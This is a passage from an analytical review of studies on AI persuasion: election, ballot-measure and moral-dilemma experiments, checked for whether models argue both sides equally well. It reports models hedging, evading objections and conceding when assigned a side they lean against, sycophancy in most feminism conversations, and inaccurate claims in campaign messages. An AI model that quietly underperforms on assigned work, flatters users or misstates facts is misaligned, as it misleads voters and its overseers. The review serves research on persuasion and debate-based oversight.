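Random assignment does not make these two figures comparable, because the first describes only Trump voters and the second only Harris voters. The conversations also covered different topics. One of the journal's referees noted in the published reviews of the manuscript, then titled *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, that Trump supporters concentrated on a few topics, such as the economy and immigration, while Harris supporters' choices varied more. A model might argue more persuasively against people's views on immigration than against their views on abortion, whichever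 candidate it argues for.

The gap of 1.6 points is also uncertain. The published regression implies that individual answers varied by about 10.5 points around its predictions. If this variation was similar in every group, and each figure comes from roughly a quarter of that candidate's supporters, the standard error of the gap is about 0.9 points. The gap would then be about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

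Randomisation makes the two conditions comparable across the whole sample, but without a control group the experiment measures only the difference between them. People who talked with the pro-Trump model ended up 2.9 points closer to Trump than people who talked with the pro-Harris model. The difference was about 3.8 points when they discussed policy and about 2 when they discussed personal qualities.

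Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. The share who would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points among those who talked with the pro-Harris model, and the share who would vote for Trump rose by 1.4 points among those who talked with the pro-Trump model. These figures cover everyone in each condition, so the audiences are alike. The 0.7-point gap has a standard error of about 0.6, so it is weak evidence that one model was more persuasive than the other.

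According to 404 Media, a technology news site, the models also had to make their candidate's supporters more likely to vote and opponents less likely to. They succeeded about equally with supporters, as the pro-Trump model raised Trump supporters' stated likelihood of voting by 2.6 points and the pro-Harris model raised Harris supporters' by 2.4. Neither model detectably discouraged opponents from voting.

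Some of the study's other results don't measure persuasion in each direction separately. When Lin and colleagues contacted participants again more than a month later, the two conditions still differed by 3.0 percentage points in the share who would vote for Harris, and by almost nothing in the share who would vote for Trump. These numbers don't show that the case for Harris lasted and the case for Trump wore off, because both compare the same two groups, and either model could have caused either difference. The two estimates are also so imprecise that they may not really differ.

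Experiments on candidates have a further complication, because a single scale from Harris to Trump combines two opinions. Someone can move towards Trump because they like Trump more or because they like Harris less. Vargiu and Nai raised this when they refereed the study, but do not discuss it in their commentary on it, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025). In a policy debate, both sides argue about one proposal, whereas a model arguing for Trump can praise him, attack Harris, or do both. Even if the model moved people equally far in both directions, that would not show it could defend either candidate equally well.

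### Canada and Poland

The experiments that Lin and colleagues ran before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland give clearer figures for each direction, because the published changes cover everyone in each group. In Canada, 1,530 people talked with a model supporting either the Liberal leader Mark Carney or the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre. In Poland, 2,118 people talked with one supporting either the liberal candidate Rafał Trzaskowski or the conservative Karol Nawrocki. The researchers again chose the model's candidate at random.

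In Canada, under the standard instructions, the pro-Carney model moved people 4.6 points towards Carney and the pro-Poilievre model moved them 5.2 points towards Poilievre. In Poland, the shift was 5.2 points for each candidate. So the apparent American advantage for the left-leaning candidate was absent in Poland, and in Canada the shift towards the right-leaning candidate was slightly larger.

The Canadian result is weak evidence of a reversal, because the gap is 0.6 points and its standard error is about 1.3. The pro-Poilievre model may also have had an advantage because 61% of participants preferred Carney at the start. This gave it more opponents to win over, and opponents moved most in the American study.

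These are two of the best results so far for directional symmetry. The 90% interval for the gap runs from about −1.6 to 2.8 points in Canada (positive numbers favour Poilievre) and from about −2.8 to 2.9 in Poland (positive numbers favour Trzaskowski). If a gap of less than 3 points is too small to matter, both results would pass an equivalence test, because both intervals lie within 3 points of zero, though Poland's only just does.

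They pass only if opinions would not have drifted without the conversation, and neither experiment had a control group to check this. A drift of a quarter of a point towards Trzaskowski or Nawrocki would change the Polish gap by half a point and push one end of the interval past 3. News can move opinion during an election campaign, although ten minutes is a short time for it to do so. Participants also knew that the model would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). If some of them moved towards whichever side it took just to be cooperative, both measured shifts would be too large and would look more alike than the real ones.

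Lin and colleagues also told some models to avoid facts and evidence. This weakened both sides in both countries:

| Candidate | Standard instructions | No facts or evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Carney | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Poilievre | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| Trzaskowski | 5.2 | 1.9 |
| Nawrocki | 5.2 | 0.4 |

The case for Nawrocki seems to lose the most, but the resulting 1.5-point gap between the two Polish candidates is only about 1.2 standard errors. The instruction was also drastic. It told the model not to use rationality or critical thinking, and a referee objected that this would severely impair the model in ways that had little to do with facts.

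When the pro-Nawrocki model argued without facts, it appeared to backfire, as people who had started out supporting Nawrocki moved 3.3 points towards Trzaskowski. Lin and colleagues say the model caused this, but there was no control group, so regression to the mean could account for some of the movement. They give this explanation for a similar result, in which people who had been 100% certain to vote became slightly less certain.

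In Poland, which candidate's supporters became more likely to vote depended on the model's instructions. Under the standard instructions, the pro-Trzaskowski model raised Trzaskowski supporters' likelihood of voting by 4.4 points compared with supporters who had talked with the rival model. The corresponding figure for Nawrocki was −2.0. The 6.4-point gap is about 2.4 standard errors, and on its own it would suggest a real advantage for Trzaskowski, the liberal candidate. But when the model argued in general terms instead of focusing on the participant's chosen issue, the figures were about −1.6 for Trzaskowski and 3.8 for Nawrocki. There is no obvious reason why general arguments would help one candidate and hurt the other, so chance seems the likelier explanation for at least part of the reversal.

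The effects in Canada and Poland were two to three times as large as in the United States. In their reply to the referees, Lin and colleagues suggest that Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump, and somewhat less about Harris, so another argument added little. If so, this could also help explain why the pro-Trump model did worse in the American policy conversations. The asymmetry would come from what the audience already knew, and it might not affect a less familiar candidate with the same views.

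### A ballot measure on psychedelics

In the week before the 2024 election, Lin and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in Massachusetts, where voters were deciding whether to legalise some psychedelic substances. The effects were much larger than for the presidential race, and few people have heard the arguments about psychedelics as often as they have heard about Trump.

The 99 people who strongly opposed legalisation at the start either talked with a model that argued for it or joined a control group. The 209 strong supporters either talked with a model that argued against it or joined a control group. The other 193 had less extreme views and were randomly assigned to hear one side.

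Compared with their control group, strong opponents moved 14.8 points towards voting yes. Strong supporters moved 5.6 points towards voting no. The case for legalisation shifted its audience more than twice as far, but the gap of 9.3 points is of borderline significance because there were so few strong opponents (standard error 4.7).

Lin and colleagues also asked about psychedelic legalisation in general, separately from the ballot measure. The shifts on that question were 17.2 and 5.1 points, a gap of about 2.6 standard errors. The limits of the scale probably don't explain the gap, since each group started near one end and the model pushed it towards the other. Neither group's view of cannabis changed detectably, so people did not simply become more favourable towards drugs in general.

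The two cases again had different audiences, so we can't tell from this which case was stronger. Strong opponents of legalising psychedelics may not have thought about it much, and may have had a general dislike of drugs that weakened when the model described possible medical uses. Strong supporters are more likely to have already looked into the subject. If so, a skilled human persuader would have found the same difference.

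The model argued both sides to comparable groups drawn from the 193 people with less extreme views. Those who heard the case for legalisation ended up 22.7 points more favourable to it than those who heard the case against. This is one of the largest effects in the literature on persuasion by language models, and it shows that the model could change people's views a lot on this issue. But this part of the experiment had no control group, and the researchers published only the difference between the two groups, so the result doesn't show whether one case was more persuasive than the other.

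Some parts of the Massachusetts experiment had control groups and others randomised the side, but none did both. The feminism experiment by Frantzi and colleagues did both, but covered only one topic.

### Which side's claims were more accurate

In the candidate experiments, models arguing for right-leaning candidates also made more inaccurate claims. Vargiu and Nai report that this was true in all three countries and across different language models.

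For the American experiment, Lin and colleagues had an AI system with web access, made by Perplexity, rate every message from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). Their regression implies an average of about 88 for the pro-Harris model's first message and 53 for the pro-Trump model's. By the fourth message the gap had narrowed, with averages of about 92 and 83, mainly because the pro-Trump model's average had risen.

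Lin and colleagues checked in several ways whether the rating system itself leaned left. On 207 news articles that professional fact-checkers had already rated, the system's scores correlated more strongly with the professionals' average (0.79) than the professionals' scores did with one another (0.62). They then showed 80 of the ratings from the election experiment to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans. On average, respondents agreed with every rating, though usually only mildly.

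These checks make it unlikely that political bias accounts for the whole gap, but they are weaker support for its exact size. The comparison with fact-checkers used a different Perplexity model from the one that rated the conversations, and news articles are easier to check than messages promoting a politician. Some messages also received lower ratings for being one-sided. A paragraph about Trump and school choice scored 20 partly because it left out the policy's drawbacks, and a paragraph praising Harris's transparency scored 0 for being subjective and biased. One-sided answers are expected from a model told to promote a candidate, and being one-sided is a different fault from being false.

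Other models were inaccurate too. Lin and colleagues gave 12 of them the opening prompts from 400 of the original conversations and found similar gaps in accuracy between the pro-Harris and pro-Trump answers. The most accurate of the 12, Qwen2.5-72b, had an average accuracy score of only 62.

In these experiments, the models' accuracy corresponded poorly to how much they persuaded people. In Canada and Poland, the models arguing for the right-leaning candidates were less accurate but shifted people just as far. In Massachusetts, according to a referee's summary, the models were accurate on both sides of the ballot measure, yet strong opponents moved much further than strong supporters. The less accurate side did worse only in the United States, where the difference may be due to chance or to the audience. None of these experiments varied accuracy alone, so they cannot show how persuasive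 the pro-Trump model would have been if it had made fewer mistakes.

### The two directions compared

The researchers tested most of these shifts against zero but published no test of the difference between the two directions. The last column therefore gives that difference in standard errors, calculated from the published estimates. For studies without a control group, this calculation assumes that opinions would not have changed on their own.

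| Study and issue | Who heard which side | Shift each way | What the researchers tested | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: minimum wage | Everyone heard the side they opposed | For 0.32 to 0.52; against 0.56 to 0.70 (five-point scale) | Each shift separately | Against ahead by 1.2 to 2.6 standard errors |
| Chen and colleagues: in-state tuition | Everyone heard the side they opposed | For 0.57 to 0.96; against 0.17 to 0.37 (five-point scale) | Each shift separately | For ahead by 3.1 to 8.2 |
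| Lin and colleagues: US election, policy conversations | Random, but the figures cover only each candidate's opponents | Harris 3.9; Trump 2.3 (points out of 100) | No test given with these figures | Harris ahead by roughly 1.8 |
| Lin and colleagues: US election, voting intention | Random | Harris 2.1; Trump 1.4 (percentage points) | Each shift separately | Harris ahead by 1.1 |
| Lin and colleagues: Canadian election | Random | Carney 4.6; Poilievre 5.2 (points out of 100) | Each shift separately | Poilievre ahead by 0.5 |
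| Lin and colleagues: Polish election | Random | Trzaskowski 5.2; Nawrocki 5.2 (points out of 100) | Each shift separately | Less than 0.1 |
| Lin and colleagues: psychedelics, strong views | Everyone heard the side they opposed | For 14.8; against 5.6 (points out of 100) | Each shift separately | For ahead by just under 2 |
| Lin and colleagues: psychedelics, less extreme views | Random | 22.7 between the two groups (points out of 100) | Only the distance between the groups | Unknown without a control group |

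## Experiments on moral questions

A model arguing about the minimum wage or a presidential candidate uses facts as well as values, so it may be more persuasive on one side because the facts favor that side. Moral dilemmas remove most of that difference. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone switches it onto a side track, where it will kill one. The scenario specifies how many people die either way, so a model arguing for or against the switch can use little besides moral reasons.

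Most of these experiments contrast two moral outlooks. A utilitarian holds that the right act is the one with the best overall result, so it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. A deontologist holds that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong whatever their results. Psychologists call cases where the two outlooks conflict sacrificial dilemmas. In the trolley problem, most people approve of flipping a switch to divert a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but they disapprove of pushing a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path, even when that is the only way to save the five.

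### Two models with opposite outlooks

Lyu and colleagues built two versions of GPT-4o, one with deontological principles and one with utilitarian ones, and confirmed in a separate study that each argued as intended. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone and then discussed them with one of the two models, chosen at random. Two weeks later, they judged the dilemmas alone again. The conversations were short, at about two and a half exchanges per dilemma.

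Counting how often people accept the sacrifice would not show which outlook had changed, because someone who accepts it more often may care more about saving lives or less about killing. To separate the two, Lyu and colleagues used process dissociation, a method that Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski applied to moral dilemmas in 2013. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act has the better overall result, so the outlooks conflict. In the other ten, a similar act does too little good to justify the harm, and both outlooks reject it. Let *r* be the share of conflict dilemmas in which a person rejects the harmful act, and *s* the share of the other dilemmas in which they reject it. Then:

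- utilitarian score: *U* = *s* − *r*
- deontological score: *D* = *r* / (1 − *U*)

The utilitarian score (*U*) measures how much more often a person rejects harm when the results don't justify it than when they do. The deontological score (*D*) measures how often the person rejects harm when they aren't deciding by the results. Someone who rejects the act in 9 of the 10 ordinary dilemmas and 5 of the 10 conflict dilemmas has a *U* of 0.4 and a *D* of 0.5/0.6, or 0.83.

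The published averages are standardised, so one unit is about one standard deviation. The second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a control group that judged the dilemmas without a model.

| | Change in deontological score | Change in utilitarian score |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, deontological model: immediately | +0.83 | −0.16 |
| First experiment, deontological model: two weeks later | +0.60 | −0.15 |
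| First experiment, utilitarian model: immediately | −0.05 | +0.84 |
| First experiment, utilitarian model: two weeks later | +0.10 | +0.68 |
| Second experiment, deontological model, against control | +0.63 | −0.60 |
| Second experiment, utilitarian model, against control | −0.10 | +0.61 |

In each experiment, the two models raised the scores they were promoting by almost exactly the same amount. In the first, the increases differed by 0.01, with a standard error of about 0.17 and a 90% interval from about −0.28 to 0.30. This is good evidence that neither model was twice as effective as the other, but a difference of about a third is still possible.

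In the second experiment, each model raised scores for its own side by a similar amount. The deontological model also lowered people's utilitarian scores by about as much as it raised their deontological ones, while the utilitarian model had no detectable effect on deontological scores. Both effects of the deontological model make people more likely to reject the sacrifice, so the case against the harmful act probably changed people's views of whether it is acceptable more than the case for it did. The first experiment gives little support for this, because the fall in utilitarian scores there was small and not statistically significant.

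After two weeks, people retained 72% of the deontological shift and 81% of the utilitarian one. The decline was statistically significant only for the deontological model, and Lyu and colleagues conclude that how long the effect lasts depends on the kind of moral inclination. But the two declines, 0.23 and 0.16, differ by only about half a standard error, which is too little to show that one effect lasts longer than the other. People were also judging the same 20 dilemmas for the third time, and some may have remembered their earlier answers.

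### From dilemmas to policies

Lyu and colleagues also tested whether a change in participants' moral outlook would affect their views on political questions that the models had not discussed. After the dilemmas, participants in the second experiment imagined that their local government was considering 11 new policies. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with each one and how likely they were to vote for it. The policies included abortion rights, legal euthanasia, the death penalty, compulsory organ donation, a ban on most private gun ownership and the torture of terrorists.

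In their analysis, the deontological model made people more deontological, which in turn reduced their agreement with 10 of the policies and their willingness to vote for each of the 11, by about 0.2 to 0.5 of a point. None of the corresponding effects was statistically significant for the utilitarian model.

These results come from a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through some intermediate change. The estimate is a product of two numbers:

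indirect effect = *a* × *b*

Here *a* is the model's effect on a moral inclination. *b* is the difference in policy ratings associated with a one-unit difference in that inclination, among people who had the same treatment and the same score on the other inclination. For abortion rights, the deontological model's *a* is 0.63 and its indirect effect is −0.52, which implies a *b* of about −0.83. The utilitarian model's *a* is 0.61 and its indirect effect is 0.07, so its *b* is about 0.11. The models changed their target scores about equally, so the asymmetry comes almost entirely from *b*. Higher deontological scores predicted opposition to the policies, while utilitarian scores barely predicted policy ratings.

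This is a weakness because the experiment randomised which model people talked to, but not their inclinations. A devout Catholic may reject both the sacrifice of one person to save five and a right to abortion. Enough people like that would make *b* negative even if changing someone's mind about the trolley problem had no effect on their view of abortion.

Lyu and colleagues predicted the asymmetry. They reason that deontologists worry most about doing wrong themselves, and voting for a new policy is an act, so the safe choice is to keep things as they are. Utilitarians want the policy with the best results but disagree about what a gun ban would do, so becoming more utilitarian moves some people toward supporting one and others away from it.

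A simpler explanation is that some people tend to say no. Someone who calls every act in the dilemmas inappropriate gets a high deontological score, and the same habit would lead them to disagree with every policy. The negative results cover both abortion rights and the death penalty, and both gun restrictions and torture, which would fit either a habit of saying no or caution about change. All 11 policies proposed something new, so the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Wording half of them as proposals to keep an existing law would help.

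An indirect effect can also differ from zero when the total effect is zero, because the treatment may push people the other way by another route. The main article gives only indirect effects, so it does not establish that people who talked with the deontological model ended up more opposed to these policies than the control group. A significant effect for one model and not the other also does not show that the two models differ. On abortion rights, their effects differ in size by roughly 2.2 standard errors. On euthanasia, the effects on agreement are −0.22 and 0.10, each with a wide margin of error, and a difference in strength could easily be chance.

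### Advice for and against the sacrifice

Earlier research used a much simpler treatment, a single paragraph of advice. For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT several times in December 2022, two weeks after its release, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes gave arguments for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They then showed each participant one of these answers before asking them to judge either the switch or the bridge version of the trolley problem.

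In both versions of the trolley problem, people were more likely to approve of sacrificing one person to save five after reading a language model's advice in favour than after reading its advice against. In the bridge version, most people approved after reading advice in favour, and most disapproved after reading advice against. Attributing the same text to a human moral adviser made little difference. 80% of participants said they would have given the same answer without any advice.

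Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could afterwards identify the adviser and the advice. They had planned this exclusion in advance, but it may have inflated the effect if people who took the advice remembered it better. The study had no comparison group without advice, so the size of the shift toward each side is unknown.

A follow-up with 1,269 people, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), tested whether the argument in the advice mattered. People followed advice with reasons no more readily than advice without them, whether they thought it came from a chatbot or a human moral adviser. The published version, *Justification optional*, suggests that people may take advice because it offers an easy way out of a dilemma. If so, the quality of the moral argument for either side may have had little effect on the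 result.

Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, repeated the experiment in Japan and added a comparison with people who had received no advice. Without advice, 50.5% approved of the switch and 22.5% approved of the push. Advice from GPT-4 moved answers about the switch in both directions but had no detectable effect on answers about the push. Krügel and colleagues found a clear effect on the bridge with groups that were slightly smaller on average than Ikeda's, which had about 110 people each. A small sample is therefore unlikely to explain the different results. Ikeda suggests that logical advice may not overcome the negative feelings that pushing someone arouses, perhaps especially in Japan. The comparison group came from a separate survey about three weeks earlier, in which people answered several questions instead of one, but this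 cannot explain why advice for and against the push led to similar answers.

Ikeda's figures also allow a guess at how far each side's advice moved people in the earlier American study of the bridge dilemma. If 22.5% of the Americans would also have approved of the push without advice, the advice in favour must have raised approval by more than 27 percentage points to produce a majority, while the advice against could have lowered it by at most 22.5. The advice in favour would then have had the larger effect, though the two populations may differ in how many people approve without advice.

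The most direct test of the two sides found the opposite. Wolff (2026), in *What Should (A)I Do?*, a doctoral dissertation, gave 1,168 people, most of them students in Germany, a series of dilemmas with deontological advice, utilitarian advice or none. For a typical person and dilemma, the fitted model implies these chances of choosing the deontological option:

- no advice: 42%
- deontological advice from an AI: 56%
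- utilitarian advice from an AI: 42%

The deontological advice moved people by 14 percentage points and the utilitarian advice by less than one. The difference between these effects is at least 2.4 standard errors from zero on Wolff's log-odds scale. The results were nearly the same when Wolff attributed the advice to a human expert, so people's opinions of AI probably don't explain the difference.

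The deontological advice was more persuasive than the utilitarian advice, but the difference is clear only in comparison with the control group. About 56% of people chose the deontological option after deontological advice, and about 58% chose the utilitarian option after utilitarian advice. In the control group, 58% chose the utilitarian option and 42% chose the deontological one.

Wolff proposes that spelling out the argument for a sacrifice draws attention to the harm and makes people resist it, but the results on two non-moral questions make a moral explanation less convincing. Half of the AI advice was deontological and half utilitarian, so if the two had been equally effective, the people who received advice would have chosen the deontological option about as often as the control group. On the six moral dilemmas, they chose it 5.8 percentage points more often. On the two non-moral questions,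 one of them a choice between a train and a bus, they chose the option labeled "deontological" 5.5 points more often. Nearly all of the 5.5-point difference comes from one question, about a scenic route, so it may be chance. Still, the tilt may have more to do with how Wolff wrote the options, or who happened to be in the control group, than with deontology.

### Everyday dilemmas

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used everyday moral choices, such as whether to keep a promise to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 after finding a buyer who will pay $300. GPT-4o wrote both altruistic advice (keeping the promise) and egoistic advice (selling to the higher bidder).

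In the second study, 490 people judged one of two dilemmas before and after reading the advice. Their answers changed by an average of 22.2 points out of 100 after egoistic advice and 14.8 after altruistic advice, a difference of about 3.3 standard errors. People in the first study had rated the altruistic advice much higher, at 78.9 out of 100 compared with 39.2 for the egoistic advice, so the advice that people rated lower seems to have changed answers more.

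These averages are of absolute changes, so they count moves away from the advice the same as moves towards it. No group answered twice without advice. If most people favoured the uncle at the start, the altruistic advice could not move them as far. The direction of the asymmetry is therefore less certain than the size of the gap suggests. A separate experiment in Wolff's dissertation found that both altruistic and egoistic advice affected everyday decisions.

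*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* describes an experiment in which participants rated, from 1 to 9, how immoral an act was, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. When the chatbot argued for a stricter view, the average rating rose from 3.19 to 4.44. When it argued for a more lenient one, the average fell from 7.49 to 7.10. Both changes were still present two weeks later.

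The case for strictness appears to be three times as strong as the opposite case, but the chatbot argued for strictness only when someone's first rating was low. These low ratings were about 2.9 points below the average first rating of roughly 6.1, while the high ratings were about 1.4 points above it. Groups that start further from the average regress more towards it, so regression to the mean would exaggerate the shift towards strictness about twice as much as the opposite shift. The researchers report that regression to the mean does not explain the chatbot's effect. This does not settle whether it explains the gap between the two directions, because their control conversations were about acts with ratings near the middle of the scale, which would barely regress.

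### Are moral judgements different from policy attitudes?

Models can persuade people in both directions on at least some policy questions and some moral questions. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, models instructed to argue liberal or conservative positions moved people towards the side they argued. The difference between sides varies in both areas. The case for in-state tuition did better than the case against it, while on the minimum wage the result depended on the measure. Among the moral experiments, deontological advice did better in Wolff's, and egoistic advice did better in the one by Landes and colleagues. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, the two models had almost equal effects on their target scores.

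The shifts on dilemmas can look much larger than those on politics. Advice reversed the majority view on the bridge dilemma in the experiment by Krügel and colleagues, while conversations about Harris and Trump left the two groups only 2.9 points apart on a 100-point scale. However, the first result is based on counting people and the second on averaging ratings. Familiarity could also explain much of the difference, since few people have a settled opinion about runaway trolleys. Effects were also large for legalising psychedelics, which few people had heard much about. Abortion, euthanasia and eating meat would make a better test, because many people already have firm moral views on them, but none of these dilemma experiments had a model argue both sides of such an issue.

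The studies are too few and too different to show whether advice affects moral judgements differently from other opinions. A fair comparison would put moral and non-moral questions to similar people in the same format, and Ikeda comes closest to this. One of Ikeda's other questions was a choice between a male surgeon with 20 years of experience and a female surgeon with 30. Without advice, 21.6% chose the man, nearly the same share as approved of pushing the stranger from the bridge. Advice to choose the man raised that share, but advice to push the stranger had no detectable effect. This suggests that some moral judgements are harder to change than other opinions that are equally unpopular at first. Wolff found no such difference, as people followed advice about as often when choosing between a train and a bus as when deciding whether to kill someone.

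## How the model's own leanings affect the case it makes

One explanation Chen and colleagues offered for their results was that models may be better at arguing for Democratic positions. A model's leaning is the position it tends to take when it isn't assigned one, and it may argue for that position more fully or readily than against it. If so, the problem is compliance, meaning whether the model argues the stance researchers assign.

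### From the assigned stance to the argument

Suppose researchers have a model argue in some conversations that a town should ban cars from its centre, and in others that it should not. The audience is neutral, the arguments on each side are equally good, and either case would move people 10 points if the model argued it in full. If the model leans against the ban, the two measured effects could still differ, because the model could fall short in several ways when it argues for the ban.

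A model that leans against a ban might refuse to argue for it. If it refuses in a fifth of conversations, and the people in them don't change their minds, the average effect of the case for the ban falls from 10 points to 8. Or the model might accept the task but argue half-heartedly, making two general remarks about clean air after giving detailed figures on lost trade when arguing the other side. A researcher who checked only for refusals would count this as full compliance.

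The model might also give every good argument for the ban but hedge by introducing each one with "some people would say". The audience would then have less reason to trust the arguments.

In a conversation, the model also has to answer objections. A participant might object to a car ban because her mother can't walk far and needs a lift to the shops. If the model changes the subject to air quality, she still has her reason for opposing the ban. If it concedes that the ban would be unfair to people like her mother, it supports her original view, and she may end up more opposed than before. Both failures weaken the case mainly with opponents, since people who already agree raise fewer objections.

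In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) recruited 266 people, some of whom debated a controversial topic with a model while others read a fixed statement. People's opinions barely changed, but the model's stated position moved substantially towards theirs. Both moved more when the model had personal information about the participant. If a model concedes more readily when it argues against its own leaning, the same instructions will produce a weaker case for the side it leans against.

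### Two sides of a conversation about feminism

The feminism experiment by Frantzi and colleagues is the most direct evidence on this, because they examined what GPT-4o did in the conversations as well as how far people moved. Their 616 participants included a group that talked with the model when it had no assigned stance. On the 11-point scale, the shifts compared with the control group were:

| Stance assigned to GPT-4o | Shift |
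|---|---|
| Feminism has not gone far enough | 0.96 towards "not far enough" |
| None | 0.37 towards "not far enough" |
| Feminism has gone too far | 0.38 towards "too far" |

The middle row suggests that GPT-4o leaned towards "not far enough". Compared with people in that row, who talked to the model without a stance, those who heard "not far enough" ended up 0.59 of a point further in that direction, and those who heard "too far" ended up 0.75 further in the other. These shifts differ by only about half a standard error. The instruction therefore seems to have changed the outcome about equally in both directions, but from a starting point that already favoured "not far enough".

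The gap was concentrated among people who disagreed with the model. The published regression implies that someone who began at 8, near the "too far" end, moved about 1.7 points after talking with the "not far enough" model, while someone who began at 2 moved about 0.6 after talking with the "too far" model. People who began at either point and heard the side they already favoured moved about 0.2.

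To see what GPT-4o had done differently, Frantzi and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to code all 452 conversations for a set of rhetorical techniques and for whether GPT-4o had addressed the reasons participants first gave for their views.

| Share of conversations | "Not far enough" | No stance | "Too far" |
|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence or examples | 98% | 73% | 88% |
| Hedging | 66% | 56% | 89% |
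| Evasive change of subject | 21% | 27% | 55% |
| Addressed the person's reasons | 84.8% | 74.4% | 51.8% |

When participants agreed with the assigned stance, the model addressed their reasons in more than 90% of conversations, whichever side it argued. When they disagreed, it did so in 82.7% of conversations when arguing "not far enough" but only 24.5% when arguing "too far". The two sides were also about equally effective at changing opinions among participants who agreed, but differed widely among those who disagreed.

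The figures on evidence fit less well. The model offered new evidence least often when it had no stance, yet those conversations moved people about as far as the "too far" ones. Frantzi and colleagues also warn that the coding of evidence was the least reliable. They checked it on 19 conversations, and Gemini agreed with a human coder on 16. The human coder had marked 17 as containing evidence, so marking every conversation that way would have produced agreement on 17. Gemini did better at coding whether the model addressed people's reasons, agreeing with one human coder on 18 conversations and with another on 16.

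Gemini's instructions for coding evasion counted a reply as a change of subject if it moved the focus to a different group. Someone who thinks feminism has gone too far will often talk about its effects on men, so the rule could count an ordinary argument for that side as an evasion. This may explain some of the difference between 21% and 55%, and Gemini may also have been less likely to code such a reply as addressing the person's reasons.

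Sycophancy, in which a model praises and placates the user and avoids real disagreement, does not explain the gap. Frantzi and colleagues found it in 87% of conversations on both sides, and it had no detectable association with opinion change, though sycophantic conversations tended to get higher ratings. Participants rated the two sides as about equally persuasive, even though one had moved people more than twice as far. A researcher who only asked people how convincing the model was, without measuring their opinions before and after, would have missed the asymmetry.

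### Reluctance or a shortage of arguments?

Frantzi and colleagues think the assigned stance conflicted with the model's leaning when it argued the "too far" side. They also offer a rival explanation, that coherent and widely accepted arguments for that side may be scarcer. In that case, a human with no leaning might also hedge and change the subject because they had less to say.

The conversations without an assigned stance can't settle this. People would move towards "not far enough" if the model leaned that way, but also if it discussed the question fairly and that side had the better arguments. The coding of hedging and evasion can't settle it either, because the researchers assigned only the stance at random. Hedging and evasion may have weakened the case, or may only have been signs of a weak case.

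The instructions make it still harder to tell, because the researchers never asked the model to persuade anyone. They told it which position it supported and added, "We would like you to maintain your stance, if tenable." The words "if tenable" allowed the model to retreat whenever it judged the position indefensible. The experiment therefore measures how firmly GPT-4o stood by each view in ordinary conversation. That is useful to know because most people encounter chatbots that way, but it is a poor guide to how well the model could argue each side if it were trying to win.

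Comparing models with different leanings would better separate the two explanations. If one side has fewer good arguments, every model should do worse on that side, but if leanings are the cause, models with opposite leanings should have opposite gaps. In the study by Chen and colleagues, models from four companies all did better arguing for the tuition policy than against it, which suggests that the gap is not peculiar to one model. But models from different companies may share a leaning, and each case in that study had a different audience.

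### Debates for and against a model's own position

In the other main experiment, Carro and colleagues set up debates on moral and other subjective questions between four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash). They told the models that winning was the primary objective and forbade them to concede, which left much less freedom to back down than in the earlier experiment.

Carro and colleagues first measured each model's beliefs, in the limited sense of which side it consistently took. They asked each model to take a clear position on 300 questions, most of them short moral scenarios. They repeated each question several times and counted the most common answer as the model's belief. Then they reworded the questions and discarded any on which even one model's answer changed, which left 145. The results therefore describe questions that all four models answered consistently,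 and might not hold for questions on which their answers vary. The researchers call their method of measuring beliefs relatively weak.

In every debate, two models each took three turns of about 200 words, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged which position was right. In the main format, neither debater saw the other's argument for a round before writing its own. Each pair debated every question twice, swapping sides, and the judge read every debate in both orders.

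Carro and colleagues summarised the results as Elo ratings, the system used for ranking chess players. The difference between two ratings gives the expected chance of winning:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

The best debater, o3, had a rating of 110.7 and the worst, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had −88.3. The 199-point difference implies that o3 should win about 76% of debates between them, and it won 80%. The researchers then rated each model separately for debates in which it argued for its own belief and debates in which it argued against it. All four models had a higher rating when arguing for their belief. They also won more often on that side in consultancy, a format in which one model argues alone and answers the judge's questions.

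Carro and colleagues conclude that this supports the premise of debate, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the result has a simpler explanation. One of their questions asks whether a judge should take a large bribe to let a defendant off. Suppose all four debaters and the model deciding the debate think the answer is no. Whoever argues against the bribe will usually win, and each win will be credited to a debater arguing for its own belief. The ratings would then show an advantage for arguing for one's belief, even if the debaters argued equally well on both sides. Swapping sides makes the comparison between two debaters fair, but it doesn't remove this problem, because a model that argues against its belief also argues a different position.

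Several details suggest that this happened often. Many of the questions have an answer that most people would accept, such as whether a student should look up answers during an online exam. The four models also tended to set the same priorities, such as consistently putting the law ahead of a promise when the two conflicted. The judge reached the same verdict on a question 84.5% of the time on average, whichever models were debating; the lowest possible figure was 50%. Carro and colleagues infer from this that the judge's prior beliefs mattered a good deal.

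A cleaner test would use questions on which the debaters lean different ways. Two models, one that leans toward a side and one that leans against it, could then argue that side against the same opponents. If the model that leans toward it won more often, neither the merits of that side nor the judge's opinion could explain the difference. The two models might still differ in general skill, but the researchers could correct for this by repeating the comparison on the other side.

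The debaters also faced a different kind of judge from the one described to them. In the published prompts, they had to convince a judge with a personality chosen to clash with their beliefs, such as a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice. The actual judge had no such personality and was told to be objective. A debater arguing for revenge might have written its case for someone who already liked revenge, and such a case would have been poorly suited to a neutral judge.

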